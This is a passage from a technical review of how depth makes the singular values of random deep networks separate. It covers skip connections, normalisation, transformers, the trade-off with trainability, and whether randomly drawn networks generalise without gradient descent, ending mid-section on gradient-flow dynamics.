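The same loss of directions occurs in functions without gates. *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks* (Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues, 2014) studies deep Gaussian processes, in which every layer is a random smooth function. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. A network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and random output weights is an example. A deep Gaussian process feeds the outputs of one such function into the next, with only n numbers passing between layers.

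For deep Gaussian processes, the link to Gaussian matrices is exact. Differentiation is linear, so the derivatives of a Gaussian process are also Gaussian. For common types of process, the derivatives with respect to different inputs are independent as well, so the Jacobian of one layer at any point is a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole function is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and each layer is an independent draw. At a single point, the Jacobian of a deep Gaussian process has the same distribution of singular values, up to scale, as that of a deep linear network of width n, even though the function itself is nonlinear.

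Duvenaud and colleagues found that in five dimensions, the largest singular value was usually much larger than the other four after six layers. This is consistent with the formula for linear networks, which gives a participation ratio of 1.7 after two layers and 1.06 after six. They also reported that for widths above 100, the singular values stayed "relatively flat for hundreds of layers", and concluded that the wide, relatively shallow networks in common use are unlikely to be severely affected. That conclusion is reasonable for the collapse to a single direction, but only the largest few singular values can stay flat for that long, because the triangle law implies that most of the others become negligible much sooner.

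The scale of the functions determines whether different inputs also end up at the same output. *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* (2017) shows that each layer multiplies the average squared distance between two outputs by at most n times the variance of the slope. If this bound is below one, the outputs converge and the function becomes constant. Making the functions steeper can prevent this convergence, but one direction will still come to dominate at each point, because the separation of singular values doesn't depend on scale.

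### Low rank everywhere does not mean low rank overall

Duvenaud and colleagues also plotted how repeated random warping changes the plane. After six layers, a round cloud of points had gathered along thin curves. After 40 layers, there was usually only one direction in which a small step from a given point changed the output. But that direction varied from point to point, and the large-scale shape of the map survived. For example, a roughly circular patch in one corner was still visible.

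A ReLU network's Jacobian can have low rank everywhere even when the function depends on more input directions than that rank suggests. For example, a small ReLU network can compute |x| + |y|, which has one output, so its Jacobian never has rank above one. The output depends on x + y where x and y are both positive, but on x − y where x is positive and y is negative, so no single direction in the plane determines it everywhere.

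The outputs can also spread out, so a low-rank Jacobian does not even guarantee low-rank representations. The map x ↦ (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), for example, sends 1 to (1, 0) and −1 to (0, 1). Its Jacobian has rank one on either side of zero, but these two representations are perpendicular, so their Gram matrix has rank two. A piecewise-linear curve with more bends can span all n dimensions of the output space while its Jacobian has rank one on every piece.

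The theorem of Haas and colleagues covers one region of inputs at a time. It does not compare the dominant directions of different regions, which share the same weights but have different gates. In a very deep random ReLU network, inputs become more similar as they pass through the layers, which suggests how these directions might differ. For two perpendicular inputs, half of the gates differ in the first layer, but only about 12% differ in the seventeenth. The last layers therefore have nearly the same gates for all inputs, and since these layers largely determine the dominant output direction, that direction should be similar across regions. The dominant input direction depends mostly on the early layers, where the gates differ most, so it can change considerably from one region to another. Such a network could respond to a different property of the input in each region, while its output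 varies along nearly the same direction in all of them.

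## Which design choices weaken or remove the effect?

Depth separates the singular values only if individual layers stretch some directions more than others. Random orthogonal weights prevent this separation completely in a linear network, and skip connections keep it within fixed limits if the layers' contributions are small enough. Batch normalisation restores directions that earlier layers have nearly lost, but layer normalisation alone can't. Current transformers combine skip connections, normalisation and widths far above their depths, so they begin training with much less low-rank bias than a plain product of matrices.

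### Unequal stretching within a layer

A product of random orthogonal matrices keeps every singular value at 1, although each factor is as isotropic as a Gaussian matrix. What matters is how unequal the squared singular values of a single layer are. Let v be their variance divided by the square of their mean. For wide isotropic layers, the recursion for the participation ratio generalises: each layer adds its own v to a running total. As long as L is much smaller than n, the participation ratio after L layers is about

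n / (1 + Lv).

A Gaussian layer has v = 1, which gives the earlier n/(L+1). An orthogonal layer has v = 0 and keeps all n directions.

Blocks cut from orthogonal matrices lie between these cases. Take a random m×m orthogonal matrix and keep only its first n rows and columns. If m = n, the block is orthogonal, and as m grows, the rescaled block approaches a Gaussian matrix. Reddy gives the distribution of the factors by which such a block changes lengths and heights. Where a Gaussian layer has χ²(n−k+1)/n, the block has a beta variable with parameters (n−k+1)/2 and (m−n)/2. The average logarithm of a beta variable is a difference of two digamma functions, so the exponents are

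μk = ½ [ψ((n−k+1)/2) − ψ((m−k+1)/2)].

For 2×2 blocks, this gives the typical growth of s1/s2 per layer:

| Size m of the orthogonal matrix | Growth of s1/s2 per layer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.89 |
| Gaussian limit | 2.00 |

For wide blocks, v is 1 − n/m, and the gap between the top two exponents is v times the Gaussian gap.

These blocks also describe ReLU networks with orthogonal weights. The sign-flipping argument for random gates still works, because flipping the signs of a row of a random orthogonal matrix gives an equally likely matrix. At a single input, about half the units in each layer are closed, and deleting them leaves a block with half the rows and half the columns. With ReLU, orthogonal weights therefore give a gap between the top two exponents of about 1/(2n) per layer, which is half the gap with Gaussian weights and the same as in a Gaussian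 linear network. They also don't stop different inputs from becoming more similar, which is the other effect of ReLU.

Smoother, sigmoid-shaped activations such as tanh can avoid the effect if the weights are orthogonal. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez, Immer and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Pennington and colleagues showing that these networks can achieve dynamical isometry, meaning that all the singular values of the input-output Jacobian stay close to 1, however deep the network is. Tanh makes this possible because it is almost linear near zero, so a small signal passes through every unit with a slope close to 1.

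### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. In a linear network, the layer then computes x + εWx, where ε sets the strength of the weight term. The layer's matrix is I + εW. The identity matrix I stretches all directions equally, so only εW can make the layer stretch some directions more than others.

For a wide Gaussian W with variance 1/n, the squared singular values of I + εW give

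v = 1 − 1/(1 + ε²)².

At ε = 1, v is 0.75, so adding a skip connection without shrinking the branch removes only a quarter of the effect. When ε is small, v is about 2ε². With ε = 1/√L, v therefore sums to about 2 over L layers, whatever L is, and the participation ratio stays at about n/3.

| Layer | Share of n after 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
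| I + W | 12% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| I + 0.1W | 84% | 34% | 4.8% |
| I + W/√L | 37% | 34% | 33% |

The same scaling limits the extreme singular values. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues, 2018) derives an equation for the distribution of the singular values in the limit of large depth and width. Apart from the strength of the skip connection, the distribution depends on the network only through one number, c, which is the width n times the weight variance (before the division by L) times the average squared slope of the activation. In a linear network with variance 1/n, c is 1, and the equation gives singular values between about 0.22 and 4.6. The largest is therefore about 21 times the smallest, and adding more layers doesn't change this ratio. Simulations with only 10 layers of width 500 matched the theory.

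With ReLU branches of the same variance, half the slopes are zero, so c falls to ½ and the range narrows to between 0.35 and 2.8. Zero slopes double the separation in a plain network, but here they only weaken the branches, because the skip connection carries the signal past them.

Akemann and colleagues point out that a product of many factors close to the identity behaves like Brownian motion, with depth acting as time. With ε = 1/√L, adding layers divides a fixed amount of time into smaller steps instead of extending it. *Deep learning with differential Gaussian process flows* (Hegde, Heinonen and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to avoid the collapse in deep Gaussian processes by replacing the separate layers with a continuous flow. In the paper's two-dimensional samples, the flow preserves rank, while ordinary layers squeeze the points onto thin curves.

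If ε stays fixed as the network gets deeper, the collapse still happens. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*, prove that for Gaussian weights the product of the matrices I + εW, scaled to unit size, converges to rank one. They don't say how fast, but a second-order expansion in ε gives the exponents

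μk ≈ (ε²/2)(1 − 2k/n).

Neighbouring exponents differ by ε²/n. With ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the expected log-gap between s1 and s2 reaches one only after about 100,000 layers. The theorem is correct for infinite depth, but it has little bearing on a residual network of ordinary size.

### Batch normalisation

During training, a network usually processes a batch of examples together. Batch normalisation takes each unit in turn, subtracts its average output over the batch, and rescales its outputs to a standard size. Suppose that two units give these outputs for four examples:

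- first unit: 1, 1, −1, −1
- second unit: 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01

Suppose a layer has two units, and its representations of four inputs lie almost on a line. Batch normalisation enlarges the second unit's outputs a hundredfold, which moves the representations to the corners of a square and raises the participation ratio from about 1 to 2. In a wide random layer, some units happen to receive very little of the dominant direction, and normalisation amplifies the variation they receive from other directions.

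Daneshmand and colleagues prove that batch normalization prevents collapse in linear networks with skip connections. Averaged over infinitely many layers, the participation ratio of the representations is at least √((1−α)n), where n is the width and α is a constant below one that depends on the network. In simulations α was below 0.9 for widths above 10, which gives a lower bound of about 10 directions at n = 1,000. The bound grows like √n only if α does not increase with width, which the simulations support but the proof does not establish.

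The theorem also requires full-rank inputs, sufficiently weak weight branches, and a unique long-run distribution for the sequence of representations. The weights must be independent, symmetric around zero and bounded, which strictly speaking excludes Gaussian weights. The proof also omits mean subtraction. In simulations with a million layers and widths from 8 to 256, however, the number of substantial singular values grew like √n even without skip connections.

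Rank one is impossible because positive and negative weights are equally likely. In a rank-one state, the outputs of any two units are proportional across the batch, so their correlation is +1 or −1. Weak branches cannot reverse its sign, so the correlation would keep the same value in every later layer. But if the long-run distribution is unique, the symmetry of the weight distribution requires the correlation to average zero, which is impossible if it stays at +1 or −1.

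Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, prove a stronger result for Gaussian weights without skip connections. Representations of different examples approach perpendicularity exponentially fast with depth, until the remaining deviation is at most about 3b/(a√n). Here b is the batch size and a is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the representations, which the theorem assumes stays positive at every layer. Under the paper's scaling, a can't exceed 1/√b, and the deviation is always below one, so the bound is informative only when n is larger than 9b³, or 9,000 for a batch of ten. Simulations give more encouraging results than the bound and confirm that the deviation falls roughly as 1/√n.

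Amplifying small differences between examples can produce very large gradients. If two examples are nearly identical, a network that makes their representations perpendicular must respond very strongly to the small difference between them. Meterez and colleagues cite a proof by Yang and colleagues that gradients grow exponentially with depth when a network combines batch normalisation with Gaussian weights. Meterez and colleagues show that orthogonal weights avoid this in a linear network whose batch size equals its width, provided the examples are linearly independent. The representations still become exactly perpendicular in the limit of infinite depth, but the expected logarithm of the gradient's size has a bound that doesn't depend on depth. That bound is of order n⁵, so it still allows very large gradients.

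In this setting, the whole network is a single matrix once the rescaling factors are fixed. It makes the batch vary more evenly across directions by stretching the directions with the least variation the most. A plain Gaussian product doesn't do this, because its singular values don't depend on the data.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation works on each example separately, subtracting the mean of the entries in the example's vector and rescaling the vector to a standard length. Rescaling does not change the angle between two vectors, so representations that have gathered along a line stay on it.

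In an otherwise linear network, the rescaling step of layer normalisation does not affect the collapse towards low rank. Scaling a vector before a matrix multiplication scales the result by the same factor, so each final representation is a scalar multiple of the network's output without rescaling. Subtracting the mean removes one fixed direction at each layer, which leaves a product of (n − 1) × (n − 1) Gaussian matrices whose singular values still separate with depth.

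*On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings* (Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach, 2023) proves that layer normalisation never reduces a quantity called isometry. Isometry compares the volume spanned by a set of vectors with their average squared length, and it is highest when the vectors are perpendicular and equally long. For two vectors of lengths 1 and 3 at an angle θ, it is 0.6 sin θ. Rescaling the vectors to equal length raises it to sin θ but doesn't change the angle, so isometry stays close to zero if the vectors are nearly parallel.

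The result changes when the network also has nonlinear activations. Joudaki and colleagues prove that in infinitely wide networks, activations followed by layer normalisation make different representations perpendicular at an exponential rate in depth. For ReLU, the subtraction of the mean is essential, because it removes the positive component that all the representations share. The rule for the cosine becomes

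cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ − 1] / (π − 1).

With the mean subtracted, perpendicular inputs stay perpendicular, and a small cosine between two inputs is multiplied by about 0.73 at each layer. RMS normalisation, a common variant of layer normalisation, doesn't subtract the mean, so it leaves every angle unchanged.

Here too, separating the examples makes the network more sensitive. By the same formula, the distance between two very close inputs grows by about 21% per layer, or roughly 14,000-fold over 50 layers.

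### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, keep one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer usually has two branches, each with a skip connection around it. The attention branch adds information from other tokens, and the feed-forward branch processes each token separately. Many transformers normalise the input of each branch but not the vectors that the skip connections carry.

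This arrangement automatically makes later branches smaller relative to the stream. If the stream starts with length one and each branch adds a random vector of about length one, the squared length of the stream grows by about one per branch, so branch number l acts roughly like I + W/√l. The sum of the values of v then grows only like 2 ln L. The participation ratio is about 22% of n after 10 branches, 11% after 100 and 7.5% after 1,000. Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar contrast for batch normalisation. Adding skip connections changed exponential behaviour in depth to a power law, while networks without them degenerated even when normalised.

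A model with the depth and width of Kimi K3 would have 186 branches, two for each layer. Treating each branch as a random matrix gives a participation ratio of about 700, or a tenth of the width, compared with the earlier estimate of 19 for a plain chain of the model's 372 matrices. This calculation is rough because it ignores how tokens interact and assumes a particular starting length for the stream, but it suggests that the architecture prevents most of the loss of directions that depth would otherwise cause.

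Attention also causes a separate kind of rank collapse, which Dong and colleagues described in 2021, in which tokens become more alike. It would occur even if every weight matrix were orthogonal. An attention branch replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over tokens, using positive weights that sum to one, and then multiplies the result by a matrix. If two tokens each give a weight of ¾ to themselves and ¼ to the other, the averaging halves the difference between them. The matrix doesn't restore this difference, because it acts on both vectors alike. After ten such layers, the difference is about a thousandth of its original size, relative to what the tokens have in common.

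The speed of this collapse depends on the attention weights, not on the ratio of depth to width, so making the network wider doesn't help. Skip connections help because they pass on each token's vector without averaging. In the two-token example, with branches of relative size 1/√l, the relative difference would still be around a fifth of its original value after 100 attention branches.

### The conflict with trainability

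Gradient descent works poorly in networks whose singular values have separated. An early layer's gradient depends on how the error changes with that layer's output, which backpropagation computes by multiplying by the transposed Jacobians of the later layers. Transposing a Jacobian doesn't change its singular values, so backpropagation shrinks some directions far more than others. In a linear chain of a hundred wide Gaussian layers with weight variance 1/n, a direction with the median singular value shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The gradient's average squared length stays the same, so you can't tell from its overall size that most of its components have vanished.

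Daneshmand and colleagues point out that if the last hidden representations have rank one, every example changes the weights of a given output unit along the same line, whatever the example contains. They trained VGG19, an image-recognition network, without batch normalisation and found that the gradients were aligned. Training followed almost the same path when they replaced the photographs with random noise.

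Without batch normalisation, ReLU networks of width 128 with more than about ten layers learned almost nothing in 75 passes through a dataset of small clothing images, while normalised networks lost only a little accuracy at 32 layers. Batch normalisation changes more than rank, so this comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. Two further experiments changed the rank directly by adjusting the starting weights. Raising the participation ratio made deep networks without normalisation trainable, and they outperformed normalised ones at large depth. Reducing the rank made normalised networks train badly.

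In 2021, Daneshmand and colleagues designed starting weights that keep the examples' representations perpendicular without normalisation. In ReLU networks of width 800, these weights avoided the usual slowdown in training with depth. Tarnowski and colleagues mention that other researchers used dynamical isometry to train a 10,000-layer convolutional network without skip connections or normalisation.

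Practitioners therefore have good reason to design networks that avoid the separation of singular values, even though it makes simple maps more probable. A deep linear network with orthogonal weights starts with no bias towards low rank. If it still learns a low-rank solution, the bias must come from the data or the training procedure.

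## Can random draws from this distribution generalise without gradient descent?

Random draws can generalise well if the network is linear and much deeper than it is wide, and the map it has to learn has rank one. In very wide networks of fixed depth, they can do no better than chance, even on a task where gradient descent provably succeeds. In ordinary image classifiers, random networks that fit the training data do much better than chance but usually worse than trained networks.

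### Guess and Check

Guess and Check draws random weights until the network fits the training examples, so it returns each function that fits with a probability proportional to that function's prior probability. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, treat this as equivalent to sampling from the posterior, which is the prior restricted to the functions that fit. The procedure never adjusts a weight, so if the network it returns does well on new data, that is because of the prior.

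*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed that this explains most of why neural networks generalise. Its volume hypothesis states that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that don't. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that this is a claim about total volume, so each region of good weights can be small if there are many of them.

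A short calculation shows why a simplicity bias could let random draws generalise. Suppose the target function has prior probability p. A function that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most 0.9^N, so Guess and Check returns such a function with probability at most 0.9^N/p. In Berchenko's random trees, the three-operation function had a prior probability of at least about one in two million, so 170 examples bring the bound below 5%. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, however many weights the network has. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace this reasoning to Berchenko and to Buzaglo and colleagues.

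The calculation does not carry over directly to linear networks with Gaussian weights, because any particular matrix has probability zero. Generalisation depends on how the prior spreads its probability over the matrices that fit the training data.

### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

Alexander and colleagues study this question using low-rank matrix sensing. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix, the target, from a limited number of measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the target's entries, with known weights. For example, if one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the measurement equals a single entry.

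Fifteen measurements of a 5×5 matrix leave a ten-dimensional family of matrices that fit exactly. But a rank-one 5×5 matrix takes only nine numbers to specify, so the measurements usually identify the target if we know that its rank is one. The generalisation loss is the average squared error on ten further measurements. Their tables of weights, treated as vectors, are perpendicular to those of the first 15, so the loss measures only errors that the training data can't detect.

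Suppose three measurements of a 2×2 matrix give 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 at the start of the second. If the matrix has rank one, the last entry must be 6. A single Gaussian layer has independent entries, so even among draws that match the three measurements, the fourth entry is a random number centred on zero. A deep product of 2×2 Gaussian layers is nearly rank one, so the fourth entry in matching draws is usually close to 6.

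### Wide networks do no better than chance

In their first theorem, Alexander and colleagues fix the depth and the target's size and let the hidden width n grow. They show that the probability that Guess and Check achieves a low generalisation loss approaches the probability that a single random draw does so without using the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities is of order 1/√n. The theorem requires an antisymmetric activation, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. Linear, tanh and sine activations meet this condition, but ReLU does not.

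The proof starts from the columns of the end-to-end matrix, where column j is the network's output for an input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. In an infinitely wide network, these outputs are jointly Gaussian. The inputs are perpendicular to each other, so with an antisymmetric activation and symmetric weights, their outputs are uncorrelated at every layer. The matrix's entries are therefore independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. With any number of hidden layers, the end-to-end matrix behaves like a single Gaussian layer, which does not favour low rank among matrices of equal size.

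Such a matrix also has independent components along any set of perpendicular directions. The training loss depends only on the measured components and the generalisation loss only on the others, so a good fit carries no information about generalisation. For finite widths, Alexander and colleagues use a known result that the probability of any convex set of matrices differs from its Gaussian value by at most c/√n, for some constant c. The matrices with low training loss form a convex set, as do those with low generalisation loss and those with both. If q is the probability that a Gaussian matrix fits, the advantage over chance is at most

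(2c/√n) / (q − c/√n).

The bound is useful only when n is much larger than (c/q)². A stricter definition of fitting makes q smaller, so the theorem does not rule out that a strict enough threshold could let Guess and Check generalise at every width. Alexander and colleagues rule this out in one special case, with two linear layers, Gaussian weights and a target of zero.

Gradient descent does better on the same kind of task. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie showing that gradient descent reaches a low generalisation loss in two-layer linear networks, with probability approaching one as width increases. The theorem requires suitable measurements and tiny starting weights, whose variance falls at least as fast as n^(−13.5). Gradient descent therefore starts from much smaller weights than the ones Guess and Check draws. Together, the two theorems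 give what Alexander and colleagues believe is the first proof that Guess and Check can generalise worse than gradient descent.

### Deep networks recover rank-one targets

The second theorem keeps the width fixed and increases the depth L. It assumes linear layers, Gaussian weights and a target of rank one and size one, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It also rescales every product to size one, so that draws neither vanish nor explode with depth. If Guess and Check then fits the data to within a chosen threshold, its generalisation loss is below a fixed multiple of that threshold, except with probability of order 1/L.

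The measurements must also satisfy a restricted isometry property of order two. This means that for any matrix of rank at most two, the sum of its squared measurements is within a fixed percentage of the sum of its squared entries. The condition excludes measurements that are all zero for some nonzero low-rank matrix. For example, if three entries of a 2×2 matrix are measured and all are zero, the fourth could be anything, even if the matrix has rank one.

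Alexander and colleagues begin the proof by setting aside the first and last layers, which connect the hidden layers to the input and output, and considering the product of the L − 2 square weight matrices between them. By the concentration results of Hanin and Paouris, except with exponentially small probability, the second singular value of this product is exponentially smaller than the first, which makes the product very close to a rank-one matrix.

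The outer layers could still spoil this by nearly cancelling the dominant direction, but only if one random direction were almost perpendicular to another. The probability that the cosine of the angle between them is below 1/L is of order 1/L, which gives the theorem's failure rate. If the cosine is at least 1/L, the outer layers increase the relative size of the remainder by at most a factor of L⁶, which the exponential decay soon outweighs. An exponentially small cutoff would also work, and would make the bound on the failure probability exponentially small.

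Suppose a draw W is nearly rank one and fits the data. The target has rank one, so the difference between W and the target is close to a matrix of rank at most two. W and the target give nearly the same measurements, so the measurements of their difference are all small. The restricted isometry property then implies that the difference itself is small, so W is close to the whole target, including the part the measurements did not cover.

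Finally, draws like this must be common enough. If near-rank-one matrices almost never fit, the few draws that did fit could be exceptions of higher rank. This can't happen because the distribution is isotropic, so every rank-one matrix of size one is equally likely. A finite number of small neighbourhoods covers all of these matrices, so the neighbourhood of the target has at least a fixed share of the probability at every large depth.

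That share can be very small. The 5×5 rank-one matrices of size one form an eight-dimensional set, so halving the permitted distance from the target makes a close enough draw about 2⁸ = 256 times rarer. With a single Gaussian layer, halving the permitted error on 15 measurements makes a fit about 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times rarer. A deep prior therefore also makes accurate fits much easier to find when the target has rank one.

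The theorem does not specify its constants, which depend on the width. It also applies only when L is large compared with n, which excludes networks with the proportions of current language models.

### Experiments with small matrices

Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on 5×5 rank-one targets of size one, with 15 random measurements and eight trials per setting. They compared Guess and Check with gradient descent for linear, tanh and leaky ReLU activations. (Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by 0.2 instead of replacing them with zero. Ordinary ReLU set so many entries to zero that Guess and Check took too many draws to find a fit.)

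In two-layer networks, Guess and Check got worse as the width increased, until it did no better than a random draw that ignored the data. With linear layers, a random draw has an average generalisation loss of about 0.24, because its entries have a variance of 0.2 and the target's squared entries average 0.04. At large widths, Guess and Check is therefore worse than always predicting zero, which has a loss of about 0.04. Gradient descent generalised well at every width, although less well with leaky ReLU than with the other activations.

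In networks of width five, Guess and Check improved as depth increased from two to ten layers, and approached the performance of gradient descent. At ten layers L/n is 2, well within the range where one direction dominates. The improvement also appeared with uniformly distributed weights, with measurements that each revealed a single entry, and without the rescaling to size one. The experiments stopped at ten layers because vanishing gradients made gradient descent too slow.

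These experiments counted a draw as a fit even if its errors were fairly large. A matrix of zeros has a training loss of about 0.04, and the width experiments accepted any draw with a loss below 0.02, which allows errors of about 70% of the size of a typical measurement. The main depth experiments used a threshold of 0.0035, which allows errors of about 30%. Even so, each trial used 10⁸ draws in the width experiments and 10⁹ in the depth experiments, with the results averaged over all the draws that fit.

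*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) derives a number of training examples that is enough for random draws to generalise, and checks it with Guess and Check on linear networks of two, four and six layers. The training data came from another deep linear network. For all three networks, the test losses of 1,000 draws with a training loss below 0.01 were consistent with the theory.

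Huh and colleagues had earlier compared training methods for linear networks, including random search, in which they drew 100,000 sets of weights and kept the one with the lowest training loss. Deeper networks gave representations with lower spectral entropy under random search, as they did under the gradient-based methods. But random search was the only method that did not reach zero training loss, so its results are not samples from the posterior. Choosing the best of 100,000 poor fits changes the prior only slightly, so the result adds little to the finding that untrained deep networks have low-rank representations.

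### Targets of higher rank

The depth theorem covers a rank-one target, which suits a prior concentrated on rank-one matrices. For other targets, the same prior can favour the wrong completion. Suppose the target is the 2×2 identity matrix and only the bottom-right entry is unknown. The rank-one completion sets that entry to 0, but the correct value is 1. A single Gaussian layer occasionally produces a value close to 1, while a very deep product almost never does.

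More measurements can rule out every rank-one matrix. Guess and Check then needs an unusual draw in which the second singular value is comparable to the first. In such a draw, the third and later singular values will probably still be far smaller, because their logarithms vary almost independently of the first two in a deep product. This suggests that a deep prior favours the lowest rank that fits the data. Alexander and colleagues do not prove this, and Guess and Check would need many draws, because comparable singular values are so rare in deep products.

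They also tested rank-two targets, using 22 measurements for matrices that take 16 numbers to specify. Guess and Check again improved with depth. However, they generated each target by multiplying a 5×2 Gaussian matrix by a 2×5 one, and the second direction of such a product typically has only about a tenth of the total squared size. Leaving it out gives a training loss of about 0.004, below the experiment's threshold of 0.01. A rank-one matrix could therefore usually count as a fit, so the experiment doesn't show that Guess and Check recovers the second direction.

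Pakman and colleagues raise a related objection to treating the volume hypothesis as a basic explanation. Whether a weight setting generalises depends on the target and the training data, so the volume of "good" weights is not a property of the network alone. They consider simplicity bias more basic because it depends only on the network and the distribution of its weights.

### Ordinary networks

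Chiang and colleagues based the volume hypothesis on experiments with image classifiers. They trained networks with several methods that use no gradients, including Guess and Check, and reported test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a few examples at a time. The training sets had to be small, because a network that labelled 32 images at random with one of two labels would get them all right about once in four billion draws.

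Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attribute the similar accuracy to the way Chiang and colleagues set the starting weights, drawing each one uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so as soon as a network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is close to zero and its gradients almost vanish. SGD then effectively stops early. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 from 16 images:

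- With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check 82.8%.
- With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check barely changed.

Guess and Check is unaffected because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network without biases does not change its classifications. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case.

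A second dispute is whether wider networks make Guess and Check generalise better. Chiang and colleagues reported that they do. They compared networks with similar training losses after dividing each network's output by the product of its layers' sizes. Peleg and Hein argue that this scaling is unsuitable for comparing different widths. When they instead divided by the steepest slope they measured in each network, the trend reversed. Average accuracy, which needs no scaling, stayed about the same for Guess and Check as width increased but rose for SGD.

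This failure is milder than the one the width theorem predicts for matrices, probably because the test data differ. The theorem covers only directions perpendicular to the training data, about which a wide network's prior provides no information. But a new image of a 7 resembles the training images of 7s, and even an infinitely wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

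The results on depth conflict more directly. Peleg and Hein found that Guess and Check consistently became less accurate as they added layers, while SGD either became less accurate or stayed the same. Deeper random networks also fitted the training data less often, which Peleg and Hein interpret as a sign that these networks compute more complex functions. An excessive preference for simple functions could also explain the poor fit, because random ReLU networks increasingly give the same label to every input as they get deeper, and a nearly constant function can't separate two classes. In contrast, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that, on a small task with spiral-shaped data, typical networks with no training errors became more accurate with depth.

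Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data explains some of the disagreement. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, whereas Yang and colleagues (2026) used far more and found that typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as carefully trained ones. To test training sets of intermediate size, Pakman and colleagues used networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1. They estimated the number of weight settings at each accuracy with the Wang–Landau method, a random walk that steers away from accuracies it has already visited often. This method can measure volumes far too small for Guess and Check to find, although some runs took more than 600 hours.

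The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network both for the most common type of random network that fits and for gradient descent on the full training set.

| Data | Training examples | Random | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
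| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

With ten classes, chance would give 10%, so the prior contributes a good deal even with 30 examples. Pakman and colleagues compared random draws with networks trained by full-batch gradient descent and by SGD, using three networks on both datasets. In all twelve comparisons, the gap between trained networks and random draws narrowed from 30 to 300 examples, but in four it widened again from 300 to 600. With 600 examples, the trained networks were still ahead by 5 to 14 percentage points.

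The gap in percentage points also shrinks partly because both methods approach 100% accuracy. For the basic network on digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as those trained by gradient descent when both had 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. More data helps random networks a great deal, but the evidence that they catch up with trained ones is mixed.

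These experiments also provide little evidence about the low-rank effect of depth. Pakman and colleagues' networks have only three or four layers of weights, with 64 or 128 units in the main hidden layer. The deeper version did better than the basic one in some cases and worse in others. At these depths and widths, a product of Gaussian matrices would be far from rank one, so the random networks' accuracy must come mostly from other features of the architecture.

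## How much of the initial bias survives training?

Low rank after training is weak evidence that the initial bias has survived, because training also pulls deep networks towards low rank. In linear networks with three or more layers, gradient descent tends to widen the gaps between the singular values. If the starting weights are very small, even slight gaps widen enough to produce low rank, so the final rank hardly depends on the initial size of the gaps. With ordinary-sized starting weights, the initial gaps matter more, although weight decay and large, noisy training steps can gradually remove a network's dependence on its starting point.

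### Why large singular values grow faster

To see what training contributes, consider gradient flow, the continuous process that gradient descent approximates when its steps are very small. Under gradient flow, each singular value of the end-to-end matrix follows a simple equation if the layers are balanced. A layer W and the next layer V are balanced if

VᵀV = WWᵀ.

Balanced layers all have the same singular values, and each left singular vector of one layer is the next layer's right singular vector for the same singular value. Each singular value s of the end-to-end matrix is therefore a product of L equal factors w = s^(1/L), one from each layer.

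Let g be the rate at which the error falls as s increases, which we can think of as the pull of the data on s. A small increase in one factor raises s by w^(L−1) times as much, so gradient flow changes each factor at the rate g·w^(L−1). Each of these L changes in turn affects s by a further w^(L−1). Adding them up gives L·g·w^(2L−2), or

ds/dt = L · s^(2−2/L) · g.

Haas and colleagues credit this equation to Arora and colleagues (2019), and show that it also holds for balanced networks with fixed gates.

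Suppose two singular values start at 0.04 and 0.01, and the data pull equally on both, with g = 1. For L = 4, ds/dt = 4s^1.5, so 1/√s falls by 2 per unit of time. For the larger value, 1/√s falls from 5 to 1 in two units of time, so s reaches 1. For the smaller value, 1/√s falls from 10 to 6 in the same time, so s reaches only 1/36. The next table gives the smaller value when the larger one reaches 1.

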